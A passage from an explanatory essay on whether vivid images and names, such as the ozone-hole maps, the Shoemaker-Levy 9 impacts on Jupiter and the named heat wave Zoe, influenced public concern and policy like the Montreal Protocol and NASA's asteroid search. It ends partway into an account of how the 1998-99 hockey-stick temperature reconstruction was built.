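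Nearly all the difference came from Republicans, 44 per cent of whom accepted "global warming" and 60 per cent "climate change". About 86 or 87 per cent of Democrats accepted either. One explanation is that "global warming" makes a definite claim about temperature, which a cold winter seems to contradict, while almost any weather is compatible with "climate change". Another is that Republicans had come to hear "global warming" as their opponents' phrase. In either case, the wording changed people's answers but may not have changed what they believed about the atmosphere. The rest of the question also contrasted warming with change, so the study cannot show how much of the gap the name alone produced.

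Campaigners and some newspapers have since adopted stronger terms, such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2024), in *Should we change the term we use for "climate change"?*, tested five terms on 5,137 Americans. People were more familiar with "climate change" and "global warming" than with the newer terms, and expressed more concern when asked about the issue in those familiar terms. The stronger terms did not raise concern, perhaps because people who already know a problem by one name gain little from a second.

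Goldwert and colleagues went further in *Climate change terminology does not influence willingness to take climate action* (2024) and asked about action. They gave each of 6,132 people in 63 countries one of ten terms and found no difference in how willing people said they were to act. With about 600 people per term, the study would probably have detected a difference of 0.16 standard deviations or more between any two terms, but it could have missed smaller ones.

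These results make it unlikely that renaming a familiar problem has much effect, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of a problem's first name. Everyone in the surveys had heard arguments about climate change for years and could draw on them whichever term they read, whereas readers in 1985 had never heard of the ozone loss under any name. Reading a phrase once in a questionnaire also cannot reproduce the effect of a whole country using it for a decade.

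### Heat wave Zoe

In July 2022 Seville became the first city to name a heat wave, calling it Zoe. Under a pilot programme, officials ranked heat waves by expected danger to health and named the worst, much as meteorologists name hurricanes. This case is closer to that of the ozone hole, because the name was new and referred to one event.

Metzger and colleagues (2024) later surveyed about 2,000 adults for *Beliefs and behaviors associated with the first named heat wave in Seville Spain 2022*. Only about 6 per cent could recall the heat wave's name without help. Those who could reported taking more precautions against the heat than other respondents, and had a higher opinion of the naming policy and the local government's response.

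The survey does not show that the name caused the precautions. People who follow the weather closely are more likely both to remember a name and to close their shutters. Suppose a fifth of residents follow the weather closely and take six precautions each, the rest take three, and only the close followers remember the name. The 6 per cent who remember Zoe would then average six precautions and everyone else about 3.4, even though the name changed nobody's behaviour. The respondents also reported their own precautions, so people with better memories of the summer may have recalled both the name and more of what they did.

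A city could find out more by randomly naming some heat waves and not others of similar severity, then comparing hospital admissions. Even then, a name that so few people remember could have only a small effect across the city. "Zoe" is also harder to understand than "ozone hole" because a first name contains no information about what is wrong or whom it might hurt.

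## Whether the ozone images and the name shaped the Montreal Protocol

On 16 September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal signed a treaty to freeze the use of CFCs and then cut it by half. Newspapers had been printing maps of the ozone hole for less than two years, and many accounts treat the hole as the cause of the treaty. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the environmental policy institute IISD, describes the treaty as "spurred on by" the hole's discovery. ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, gives much the same account, and Discover makes the causal claim in a headline, *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action*.

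The ozone maps shaped the treaty only if negotiators saw them, changed their minds because of them, and signed something they would not otherwise have signed. There is good evidence that negotiators saw the maps, but much less that the maps changed the treaty.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Twenty countries sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which has no controls on CFCs |
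| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the British readings from Halley Bay |
| November 1985 | The *New York Times* prints NASA's map |
| Mid-1986 | An international scientific assessment includes the maps in colour |
| September 1986 | An alliance of American CFC producers and users accepts international controls |
| December 1986 | Formal negotiations begin |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
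| 30 September 1987 | Scientists announce new evidence from Antarctica that chlorine is destroying the ozone |
| March 1988 | A scientific panel reports ozone losses over the northern hemisphere |
| 1990 | Governments agree in London to phase out CFCs |

### Who had to change their minds

The final negotiations took only nine months, according to the dates in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate that the main opponent of controls was the European Community (EC), which then had twelve members (*The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, 2005). Japan and the Soviet Union also resisted, while the United States, Canada, Norway and several other countries wanted strong limits.

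The EC relied heavily on data and arguments from a few chemical companies, including ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. Company executives often served on official delegations. Benedick recalled that the Americans once found an official EC instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

A strong treaty therefore depended on the Europeans giving way. It also depended on the White House keeping to the American position, which some members of the Reagan administration tried to reverse in 1987. If the maps affected the treaty, they probably did so by helping to persuade either the Europeans or the White House.

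### The decision to leave the hole out

During the talks, according to Benedick, most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly. Their models had not predicted it, and something other than CFCs might have caused it. The negotiators worked instead from predictions of average global ozone loss.

*Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy* (2023), a study in the *British Journal for the History of Science*, makes the fullest case for the influence of the maps. But it accepts that leaving out the hole was the official strategy, which the United States successfully pressed on the other governments. It quotes Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, as finding that all the records fit the claim that negotiators "did not consider the Antarctic ozone hole".

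Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA who chaired the international ozone assessments, advised American officials to argue for the treaty as if there were no ozone hole. He explained why in a 1995 conversation, the transcript of which was published in *Interview with Robert Watson* (Grundmann, 2015). He had feared that governments would justify the treaty by blaming the hole on CFCs, and that this argument would backfire if the hole turned out to be natural. He thought the threat to ozone worldwide was reason enough for a treaty.

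Because of this strategy, the official records are poor evidence of how much the hole influenced the negotiators. Delegates who had agreed not to use the hole as an argument would have kept it out of the records whether or not it worried them. Its absence does count against the simplest popular account, in which governments saw the hole and wrote a treaty to close it.

Benedick's own account deserves more weight because he led one side of the talks, but he had a reason to play down the hole's influence, since he presents the treaty as a triumph of foresight. He is also not reliable on every detail, because in the same testimony he repeats the story that satellite computers automatically rejected the low readings, which Bhartia and McPeters have corrected.

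### What was already under way

Governments signed the Vienna Convention two months before the British paper appeared. The convention committed them only to research and cooperation, but that year they also authorised the United Nations Environment Programme to reopen talks on controls, with the aim of finishing within two years. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, roughly fit this timetable.

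The United States had banned most CFC sprays in the 1970s. A 1977 law also allowed its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate, without waiting for proof, any substance it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger people. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes how Benedick used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to help persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real. By the time the talks opened, the American negotiators had a strategy and considerable support at home.

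Watson also mentioned that CFC emissions rose steeply after the recession of the early 1980s. The recession had caused them to level off, which made some people complacent. The rise would have made controls seem more urgent even if nobody had measured ozone in Antarctica.

Some accounts also emphasise that industry had substitutes. The companies probably had good reason to expect them, but they did not have a full set ready to sell. Physics Today's *Climate warriors skirmish in the media over ozone memories* (2015) quotes George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, who credited DuPont with developing replacements at a reasonable cost and described the policy as insurance. But Watson recalled that industry had stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, which he thought set the work back by up to a decade, and that the toxicity tests alone took several years. Benedick told the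 Senate that the treaty's targets were at first beyond the best available technology.

These rival explanations are partly connected to the hole. The American alliance, which represented about 500 companies, accepted international controls sixteen months after the British paper. Benedick attributes this to the growing scientific consensus. But in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer* (2021), Andersen, who later co-chaired the treaty's technology panel, says that companies which used CFCs "panicked" when they heard about the hole and rushed to find alternatives.

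If Andersen is right, the hole helped cause one of the changes that people cite as evidence that the Protocol would have happened without it. But he was speaking more than thirty years later, about the companies that bought CFCs. The producers had more to lose, and the 2023 study finds that even the largest American companies opposed a binding treaty until the last months of negotiations.

The American position also became stronger after the discovery. The environmental writer Donella Meadows reported in a column at the time that in November 1986 American negotiators stopped advocating an aerosol ban and began to suggest a 95 per cent cut in all CFC production. Watson said that the hole was "irrelevant on paper" for the American government, which had already decided to push for a treaty. The hole could still have influenced how large a cut the government wanted, but the dates do not show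 that it did.

### The maps in the negotiating rooms

Watson used NASA's maps from early on. In October 1985 the American embassy in London invited Farman to a meeting where Watson shared the latest ones. Farman remembered that things moved much faster after that. The three-volume international assessment of 1986 printed several of the maps in colour, and they also appeared at Senate hearings. Delegates and officials who followed the subject almost certainly saw them.

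One delegate, whom Grundmann interviewed for a 1997 article, recalled that Watson also showed pictures of the ozone hole at the start of the negotiations in Montreal. The delegate compared this to a judge ordering a jury to disregard something it has already heard: "You can strike it from the record but it's in their brain."

Watson believed the hole had been "very important" for the Europeans, although he called this "a very personal deduction". He told Grundmann that he could show the data very vividly, and that the satellite images especially made an impression because they showed a hole the size of Antarctica opening every spring. He also said he had tried to make clear that nobody had yet proved human activity was the cause.

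The 2023 study goes further and argues that Watson's frequent use of the maps was a form of persuasion, despite his public neutrality. This seems a little unfair, because people would expect the chairman of a scientific assessment to show the most important new finding in his field, and leaving it out would also have been a choice. Watson did once recommend a policy in public. When Senator Chafee asked him about regulation at a hearing, he suggested at least a global freeze and a cut of about 20 per cent, much less than the treaty later required.

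The main weakness of this testimony is that both witnesses were describing other people's minds. Watson judged what had moved the Europeans, and the delegate described what stayed in "their" brains. Experiments by Collins and colleagues suggested that people tend to overestimate how far vivid material sways others. A statement from a British, French or German official that the maps had changed his own position would be much better evidence.

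Hindsight is also a problem, because by the 1990s it was widely known that the hole was real and that CFCs had caused it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a delegate who saw the maps change minds would have an 80 per cent chance of later saying so, and that a delegate who saw no such change would still have a 40 per cent chance of saying the same, because the hole had since become so famous. The testimony would then only double the odds that the maps had mattered, raising a 50 per cent probability to about 67 per cent.

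The political scientist Karen Litfin also thought the hole mattered. She accepted that the negotiators had officially ignored it, but wrote that it created "a sense of crisis" among them. On this view, the hole made delegates less willing to wait for certainty, even though they could not cite it as a reason. This is plausible, and it would explain why governments accepted such large costs on such incomplete evidence. Outside Antarctica there was still no clear loss of ozone, and according to Benedick the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease.

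But scientists and officials had been building an argument for precaution since the 1970s. The political scientist Peter Haas credits an informal international network of them, including Watson and Benedick, with shaping the protocol. Its members trusted the science and agreed that governments should act before they had proof. The maps may have helped this network persuade others, or its members may have succeeded because they wrote the assessments and served on the delegations.

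Even if the hole created a sense of crisis, it is hard to say how much of that came from the images. Delegates could have been just as alarmed to hear that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent and that nobody knew why. The effect of the name is even harder to isolate. The 2023 study credits the word "hole" along with the maps, but it describes no delegate who responded to the word alone, so Ungar's argument about the broken shield remains untested in this case.

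### Newspapers and television

The pictures could also have influenced governments through voters. Grundmann counted newspaper articles and found that American coverage of ozone rose rapidly in 1986 and 1987, though it focused on politics and the negotiations rather than the science. Ozone still received fairly light coverage compared with the Chernobyl accident or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. German newspapers printed much less about ozone than American ones did.

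Few of the articles included a picture of the hole. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, put a scientist and an ice shelf on its cover in August 1987 and did not show the hole on a cover until November. Cartoons of the hole became common only after the signing, and the *Der Spiegel* cover that alarmed German readers appeared two months too late to affect the treaty.

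Television did more to spread the maps, and it could show them in colour and in motion when most large newspapers still printed in black and white. The 2023 study drew on broadcasting archives in several countries. In October 1986 the French channel Antenne 2 showed NASA's animations on its news with photographs of the whole Earth. A Swiss science programme in March 1987 combined the animation with a graph of falling ozone above the Swiss town of Arosa, where measurements went back to 1926, and reported an estimate that skin cancer would rise by 12 to 24 per cent. The American documentary *The Hole in the Sky* aired in the United States in February 1987 and in Britain on 3 September, less than two weeks before the signing.

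These broadcasts show that many people could have seen the hole. The study concludes that a large Western audience had seen the images and "been convinced" by them, but it offers no surveys of what viewers believed before and after. It also acknowledges that public pressure cannot be quantified, and calls the images' overall role in the treaty "important (although unquantifiable)". This wording fairly describes the evidence, but calling the role important is still a claim about its size.

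The evidence of public attention is also weakest for the EC, which had to make the largest concession. In West Germany, the home of Hoechst, the press paid relatively little attention before the signing. If the images helped persuade the EC, they probably did so mainly through presentations to officials.

### Hats and sunglasses

Ridicule may have influenced the American position more clearly than the ozone map did. Late in the talks, opponents of controls in the Reagan administration argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The proposal leaked, newspapers mocked it as Interior Secretary Donald Hodel's "Ray-Ban plan", and Herbert Block drew a cartoon about it.

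Benedick told the Senate that the resulting backlash from Congress, scientists, the media, the public and the White House itself eventually led Reagan to decide personally in favour of strong controls. Benedick was not a neutral observer, because the same opponents had tried to have him removed as chief negotiator. But his account connects a public reaction to a particular decision, which nobody has done for the ozone map.

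It would also be a case of a vivid image working by making one side look foolish. People could find the sunglasses absurd without understanding ozone chemistry, but they had to believe the danger was real. The hole may have helped convince them. Lee Thomas, who headed the EPA at the time, wrote in 2015 that the hole over the Antarctic had been the early indicator of ozone loss, according to Physics Today. He was arguing for action on climate change, so the comparison suited his purpose.

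### A cut of half in 1987 and a phase-out in 1990

The size of the cut is another clue to what the negotiators had in mind. A long-lived gas builds up until the amount that breaks down each year equals the amount released:

final amount = yearly release × average lifetime

Halving the release therefore halves the final amount, but that can still be far above today's. Molina and Rowland had predicted that the two main CFCs would reach 10 to 30 times their early-1970s level. With half the release, they would still have reached 5 to 15 times that level.

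The hole had opened once chlorine over Antarctica passed about two parts per billion, according to Benedick, and by the late 1980s the atmosphere contained about three. A treaty intended to close the hole would have had to lower chlorine by a third, but the 1987 treaty would have let it keep rising. This fits the claim that the negotiators did not base the figures on the hole, but it is not conclusive. The final text was a compromise with governments that wanted much weaker controls, and alarm about the hole might still have raised the cut from 20 per cent to 50.

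The case that the ozone hole influenced the treaty is much stronger for the period after the signing. Two weeks later, scientists announced the first results of NASA's 1987 research flights. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, which Watson had set up to compare the satellite and ground records, confirmed that CFCs and related gases caused the hole. It also reported small but significant ozone losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Benedick calls the proof of the hole's cause a "smoking gun" and writes that governments then moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

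Bhartia and McPeters likewise write that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing in 1987, but that it did much to persuade the public and policymakers to accept the phase-out. Both belonged to the NASA team that made the first maps, so one might have expected them to claim more influence for the hole.

Ratification, in which each country formally accepts a treaty, came between the two agreements. In February 1988, a month before the panel announced its findings, a US Senate committee report called the Montreal Protocol the most significant environmental agreement in history. The full Senate then approved it unanimously. American support therefore did not depend on the panel's proof, although the committee could have known about the Antarctic results from the previous autumn.

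The London agreement is better evidence that the measurements influenced policy than that the pictures did. By 1990 governments had proof of what caused the ozone loss, signs of loss above their own countries and a calculation that stabilising chlorine levels without reducing them would make the Antarctic loss permanent. They also knew that the models behind the 1987 treaty had underestimated the damage. Any of these would have been a good reason to phase out CFCs even without the pictures. The public had seen many more pictures of the hole by then, but the pictures and the proof spread over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate.

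### Records that could settle the question

The best evidence would be in European government files from 1986 and 1987. The EC sent its delegates written instructions, and successive drafts would show when its position changed. If the position softened soon after one of Watson's presentations, and officials cited the hole as a reason in internal papers, the case for influence would be strong. If the change instead followed new advice from ICI or Atochem, the hole would look much less important, unless the companies had changed their minds because of it.

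To separate the effect of the maps from that of the measurements, historians would need to know what each official had seen. Some may have read only the British paper or a written summary, while others may have attended a presentation with the maps. If the two groups recommended similar controls, the maps probably added little. The comparison would be rough, because officials who attended presentations may already have been more concerned. Notes written at the time would at least avoid the hindsight in later interviews. Historians could answer only part of the question from American files, since Watson thought the hole had mattered most to the Europeans.

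## The comet impacts on Jupiter as a visible demonstration

Ozone loss is invisible, so NASA had to turn its readings into colours for people to see it. In July 1994, by contrast, people could watch a comet hit Jupiter. The collision was a demonstration, an event people can watch that shows a mechanism at work somewhere harmless. Firefighters give one when they burn down an empty house to show how quickly a fire spreads, whereas a chart of house fires by year is a display of data.

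A display of measurements, such as an ozone map, can show how much or how often, but viewers have to trust whoever chose the readings, the scale and the colours. A demonstration, such as the comet impacts on Jupiter, shows that something can happen and roughly what it looks like, though a single one is little evidence of how often it happens. The distinction isn't sharp, since the published pictures of Jupiter also involved filters and image processing. But *The State of Planetary Defense* (Reddy, 2019) notes that the impact marks were visible even in backyard telescopes. Amateurs could therefore check the marks from home, which they couldn't do with an ozone map.

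### A collision with a date

Carolyn Shoemaker, Eugene Shoemaker and David Levy discovered the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 in March 1993. Jupiter's gravity had already torn it to pieces, probably in July 1992. Over the following months astronomers worked out that the pieces were orbiting Jupiter rather than the sun, and that they would crash into the planet in July 1994.

Observatories had about a year to prepare for the impacts, according to NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense*. Astronauts had recently repaired the Hubble Space Telescope, which took the best pictures. The Galileo spacecraft, still 238 million km from Jupiter, had a direct view of the planet's night side, where all the fragments fell. That side was hidden from Earth, but the fragments hit close to the edge that was rotating into view, so telescopes saw some of the impact sites within minutes.

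The 21 fragments struck Jupiter between 16 and 22 July. Hammel (2019), in *What the Shoemaker-Levy 9 Impact Taught Us*, describes about a dozen scientists packed around a monitor in a Baltimore basement while a National Geographic television crew filmed them. She had doubted that Hubble would detect anything. When a bright spot appeared at the edge of Jupiter, she pointed to it with a pencil and asked whether it was a moon. A colleague looked it up and found that no moon should be there. The next image showed a plume rising thousands of miles above the clouds, and she went upstairs to interrupt the press conference.

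NASA held at least one Hubble press conference a day during the week of the impacts. Editors knew the dates in advance and had new pictures all week, though nobody knew how the pictures would turn out. They could not plan for an earthquake in this way, and the ozone loss had no particular day on which to report it. The dark scars on Jupiter had faded noticeably after a month but lasted for several months.

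### Marks the size of the Earth

Readers of an ozone map have to learn what the colours mean and what value is normal, but the pictures of Jupiter showed a dark mark on a pale disc where there had been none the day before. Everybody knows that a hard blow leaves a mark, so the word "scar" fit what people saw and needed no explanation.

Few people know how big Jupiter is, so the pictures alone gave no sense of scale. Comparing the marks with the Earth provided one. The asteroid scientist Clark Chapman told a House subcommittee that the comet had created zones of devastation as large as the Earth (Chapman (1998), in *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*).

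Comparing the scars to the Earth's size is accurate but a little misleading. Jupiter has no solid surface, and the scars were sooty debris spread high in its atmosphere. An Earth-sized scar does not mean that the same fragment would have burned the whole Earth. The comparison does give the right idea about dust, the main danger from a large impact on Earth. Chapman described dust dimming sunlight for months, perhaps a year, until farming virtually stopped and people starved in countries far from the crater.

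### Six million megatons or a billion

The largest impact released as much energy as six million megatons of TNT, hundreds of times more than all the world's hydrogen bombs combined, according to *Moon and Jupiter* (Benningfield, 2019). But *An Open Letter to Congress on Near Earth Objects* (2003), which asked for more money to search for asteroids, put the comet's explosion at "a billion megatons", about 167 times as much. Even if all 21 fragments had matched the largest, the total would have been 126 million megatons. The letter's signers included two of the comet's discoverers, Carolyn Shoemaker and Levy, and Bruce Joel Rubin, a screenwriter of the comet film *Deep Impact*.

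A rough calculation shows which figure is more believable:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Benningfield gives the fragments a diameter of up to about a mile (1.6 km) and a speed of 125,000 miles an hour (56 km a second). A ball of that size, as dense as water, would have a mass of about 2.2 billion tonnes and release about 800,000 megatons. It would have to be about 3 km across to release six million megatons, and about 17 km across to release a billion, which is much wider than the object scientists associate with the end of the dinosaurs. The billion-megaton figure is almost certainly wrong, and even six million may be too high.

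The letter gives a speed of 40,000 miles an hour for the asteroid that made Arizona's Meteor Crater, about a third of the comet's speed at Jupiter. At that speed a fragment would carry about a tenth of the energy, so six million megatons would become roughly 600,000. *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (Morrison, 2002) puts the threshold for a worldwide disaster at around a million megatons. The largest fragment would have been close to that threshold even at an asteroid's speed, and comets usually arrive faster.

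### What Jupiter taught about the Earth

Astronomers already had a way to estimate how often large objects hit planets. They can count the craters on a surface whose age they know, such as parts of the Moon, and divide by the age:

impacts per year for a given area = craters in that area ÷ age of the surface in years

Astronomers can check estimates of the impact risk against the number of asteroids that telescopes find near the Earth. In January 1994, six months before the comet struck Jupiter, Clark Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, estimated in *Nature* that an American had a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from an impact, the same as from an airliner crash.

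Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Chapman thought an impact capable of wrecking civilisation happened once every few hundred thousand years and could kill billions. If one came every 300,000 years and killed a quarter of humanity, each person's risk of dying from an impact would be 1 in 1.2 million a year, or about 1 in 18,000 over 65 years.

The comet hardly changed this estimate. Jupiter is much larger than the Earth, with much stronger gravity, and it had probably captured this comet decades earlier. The collision would have been about equally likely whether the Earth's true impact rate was half the accepted figure or twice it, so its likelihood ratio on that question was close to 1. The collision was much stronger evidence against the belief that giant impacts ended long ago. Few specialists held that belief in 1994, but many other people may have, and Hammel lists its refutation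 among the event's main lessons.

Hubble followed four plumes from comet fragments of different sizes. Contrary to predictions, all four rose to the same height. This finding helped researchers improve their models of very large explosions in an atmosphere.

Landis, Johnson and Fast report in *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that astronomers have since seen ten more objects hit Jupiter. Together, these impacts are better evidence of how often such collisions happen than the first one was, though none became nearly as famous.

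The comet probably made more difference to how much attention people paid to impacts. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, had told his colleagues in March 1993, "None of our friends, relatives, or constituents have ever been killed by an asteroid." That was still true after July 1994, but people who tried to imagine an impact now had a recent one to remember. The press conferences and television coverage gave many people the chance to see it, though they don't show what viewers concluded about Earth.

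### The order of events in Washington

Many accounts say the comet prompted Congress to act. Benningfield writes that the impacts led Congress, a few years later, to order a search for dangerous objects. NASA's account says Congress gave the order by 1998, with the Hubble pictures fresh in members' minds. But Howell, in *Shoemaker-Levy 9*, writes that Congress authorised NASA to look for more of these objects after the release of two films in the late 1990s, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*. The dates of the main events resolve most of this disagreement.

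| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1992 | NASA's Spaceguard report proposes a search for large asteroids |
| March 1993 | House hearing on the impact hazard; discovery of the comet |
| 16–22 July 1994 | The comet hits Jupiter |
| 3 August 1994 | Date of the House report on a NASA bill that asks for a catalogue of large objects |
| August 1994 | NASA appoints a search committee under Eugene Shoemaker |
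| June 1995 | Shoemaker's committee publishes its plan |
| 8 May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | NASA tells a House subcommittee that it is committed to finding 90 per cent of large objects within a decade |
| 1 July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens |
| 30 December 2005 | A search for smaller objects becomes law |

The decisive request came in 1994, after the comet struck Jupiter and almost four years before either film. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) reprints the request for NASA to catalogue within ten years, "to the extent practicable", every comet and asteroid wider than 1 km whose orbit crosses the Earth's. When NASA announced the Shoemaker committee that August, it said Congress had told it to prepare a plan.

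The films also came too late to inspire the 1998 goal. Chapman testified on 21 May that NASA had "recently adopted" the 90 per cent target in its strategic plan but had not funded it. *Deep Impact* had been in cinemas for 13 days, and an agency is unlikely to rewrite its strategic plan that quickly. NASA opened an office to coordinate the search later that year, but it had been considering one since a meeting of researchers in March, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* (1998).

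The films may still have helped draw attention to the hearing. Chapman mentioned *Deep Impact* several times and said it had probably already earned more than the whole search would cost. There had also been headlines in March about an asteroid that might hit the Earth in 2028, though astronomers withdrew the warning the next day.

Congress probably did not pass a binding order in 1998. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, lists the House committee's 1994 request and the 2005 law, but for 1998 it mentions only the new office. The "1998 mandate" therefore looks like a promise NASA made to a subcommittee. The 1994 request was also weaker than a law, since Morrison records it only as an amendment to the House version of the bill.

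### Whether the comet caused the request

The timing suggests that the comet impacts helped prompt political action. Chapman recalled that the 1992 report "was filed, but little was done", whereas the House report appeared twelve days after the last fragment fell.

But the same committee had wanted such a survey before the comet hit Jupiter. It had ordered the studies that led to the 1992 report, partly because an asteroid had passed close to the Earth in 1989. That report had singled out objects wider than 1 km and said that a survey could find most of them within a decade. Brown also held his hearing in the month of the comet's discovery, before anybody knew that it would hit Jupiter.

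The twelve days are weaker evidence of the comet's influence than they seem, because the committee needed a NASA bill to amend and such bills tended to come up about once a year. If the committee would have made the request within the next four years anyway, the chance of its doing so in 1994 was about one in four. If the comet prompted the request, 1994 was nearly certain. That gives a likelihood ratio of about four, which would raise the probability that the comet prompted the request from 50 to 80 per cent. The figures are rough, but they support the view that the comet affected when the committee acted, and perhaps whether it acted at all.

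The comet may also have helped people inside the government who were already arguing for tracking asteroids. An Air Force team under Lindley Johnson had been trying to persuade the service's leaders to do so, and NASA writes that the team's research became a major part of an Air Force study once the comet was on course for Jupiter. Johnson later became NASA's first planetary defence officer. He also co-wrote the history by Landis and colleagues, which credits the comet with "significant impetus", so his account is well informed but not detached.

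### A plan without a search

The 1994 request led to another plan, in which Shoemaker's committee proposed two new telescopes with 2-metre mirrors, costing $24 million over the first five years and about $3.5 million a year after that. Three years later Chapman told the subcommittee that "we are not conducting the Spaceguard Survey". Astronomers had charted about 245 of an estimated 2,000 large asteroids, and at that rate they would need nearly a century to find 90 per cent.

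According to a NASA summary of the hearing, *Asteroids* (1998), subcommittee chairman Dana Rohrabacher complained that the agency could find $50 million for the vice president's project to send pictures of the Earth into people's living rooms, but not a few million to look for asteroids. NASA's witness replied that the agency had doubled the search budget, to $3 million.

The search then went better than expected from its budget. NASA reached the 90 per cent goal at the end of 2010, about two years late. Electronic detectors had improved, and astronomers had also found that there were fewer large asteroids than they had thought. By 2002 they estimated that there were between 900 and 1,300.

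The resulting catalogue is a list of orbits that few people would want to look at, but it changed the estimate of the risk far more than the comet did. Each asteroid that astronomers find and rule out is one fewer that could strike without warning. If they find 90 per cent and none is on course to hit Earth, about a tenth of the original risk of a surprise impact remains.

In 2005 Congress passed a law that set a new goal of finding 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. By 2005 the search's own discoveries were also making news. At a 2002 hearing, members of the U.S. House of Representatives heard that recent public attention was partly due to near misses the survey had discovered. The open letter of 2003 listed several of these alongside the Jupiter impacts. Eleven years after the impacts, the comet was still a useful example for campaigners, but they now had many others.

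Dreier (2019) points out in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the 2005 law specified no funding for the new goal. The figures below come from him for 2008 onwards and from records of the time for earlier years. The 2001 and 2002 figures are in a hearing document published by SpaceRef. From 2016, the totals include DART, a spacecraft NASA built to knock an asteroid off course.

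| Fiscal year | Total funding (million dollars) | Amount for DART |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1998 increase | about 1.5 | – |
| 1998 | 3 | – |
| 2001 | 3.5 | – |
| 2002 | 3.5 | – |
| 2003 | about 3.5 | – |
| 2008 | 3.3 | – |
| 2009 | 3.7 | – |
| 2010 | 5.8 | – |
| 2011 | 7.8 | – |
| 2012 | 20.4 | – |
| 2013 | 20.5 | – |
| 2014 | 40.5 | – |
| 2015 | 40 | – |
| 2016 | 50 | 6.4 |
| 2017 | 60 | 16.1 |
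| 2018 | 76 | 41 |
| 2019 | 157 | 98 |

Funding barely changed for a decade after 1998, whatever Congress asked for. Dreier, of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, attributes the later increases to other priorities. The White House first proposed about $20 million in 2010, when it dropped a plan to return to the Moon and began to consider sending astronauts to an asteroid. It proposed $40 million when NASA wanted to bring a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon and first had to find a suitable one. Congress funded DART before NASA formally asked for money, probably because the Maryland laboratory that managed it was running out of planetary missions to build.

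His explanation for DART is partly guesswork about motives, but NASA cited the astronaut missions in its budget requests as a reason for the earlier increases. The comet seems to have helped put the search on the agenda, but it had little visible effect on government spending.

### The videos from Chelyabinsk

On 15 February 2013 a rock about 18 metres wide exploded above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Dashboard cameras and phones filmed the fireball, and the blast damaged buildings and injured more than 1,000 people. The National Academies put the explosion's energy at about 440 kilotons, nearly 30 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The largest impact on Jupiter released six million megatons, about 14 million times as much as the Chelyabinsk explosion.

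Chelyabinsk was an accident rather than a demonstration, because it hurt people. The videos were in one respect more vivid than the pictures of Jupiter, because they showed an ordinary street that could have been the viewer's own. The lack of warning also gave the event considerable signal value, since it showed that a rock could still arrive unnoticed after fifteen years of organised searching.

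NASA's search budget doubled the year after the Chelyabinsk explosion, but Dreier points out that the White House had settled on its $40 million request beforehand. The explosion may have made it harder for Congress to refuse the request. But Congress had also granted the full request in each of the two previous years, so the videos probably had little effect on the increase.

They may have had more influence on how NASA organised the work. The agency opened a planetary defence office in January 2016, and Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg (2022), in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, place this new role after Chelyabinsk and see it as a sign of growing concern about impacts. But three years is a long gap, and the 2014 audit had recommended a more formal programme in the meantime. The search that Congress ordered in 2005 would not have protected against the Chelyabinsk object, because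 it covers only objects at least 140 metres wide.

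## The hockey-stick temperature graph as an emblem

The temperature graph that Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published in 1999 was hard for readers to check. It covered a thousand years in the Northern Hemisphere, but thermometers have tracked temperatures over large areas for only about 150 years, so readers had to trust a statistical estimate for the earlier period.

### Building the curve

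The estimate came from proxies, which are natural records that vary with temperature. A tree near the cold limit of its range, for example, tends to grow wider rings in warm years. Rain and disease also affect growth, so a single tree is an unreliable record of temperature, and researchers look for what many records have in common. Mann, Bradley and Hughes (1998) did this in five steps in *Global-scale temperature patterns and climate forcing over the past six centuries*.

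1. They collected 112 records that went back to 1820 or earlier, including tree rings, ice cores, corals and some long weather records. Where one region had a great many tree-ring records, they replaced them with a few patterns that the records shared, so that the region would not dominate the result.
2. They looked for the main patterns in thermometer readings from 1,082 parts of the globe since 1902. For this they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a large set of records. The first pattern was mostly worldwide warming, and it accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in the hemisphere's average temperature.
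3. They calibrated the proxies. For the years 1902–80, which both kinds of data cover, they worked out how each proxy had varied with each pattern.
4. They worked backwards. For each earlier year they calculated how strong each pattern must have been to fit the available proxies best. This gave an estimated temperature map for the year, and the average over the hemisphere became one point on the curve.
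5. They tested the estimates against thermometer readings from 1854 to 1901, which they had kept out of the calibration.

Their score for the test compares the errors with the temperatures themselves, measured as departures from the 1902–80 average:

share explained = 1 − (sum of squared errors ÷ sum of squared actual departures)

Perfect estimates would score 1, and guessing the 1902–80 average every year would score 0. Estimates of the hemisphere's average temperature scored about 0.7 to 0.8 with all 112 records, and 0.4 to 0.5 with only the 22 that reached back to 1400.

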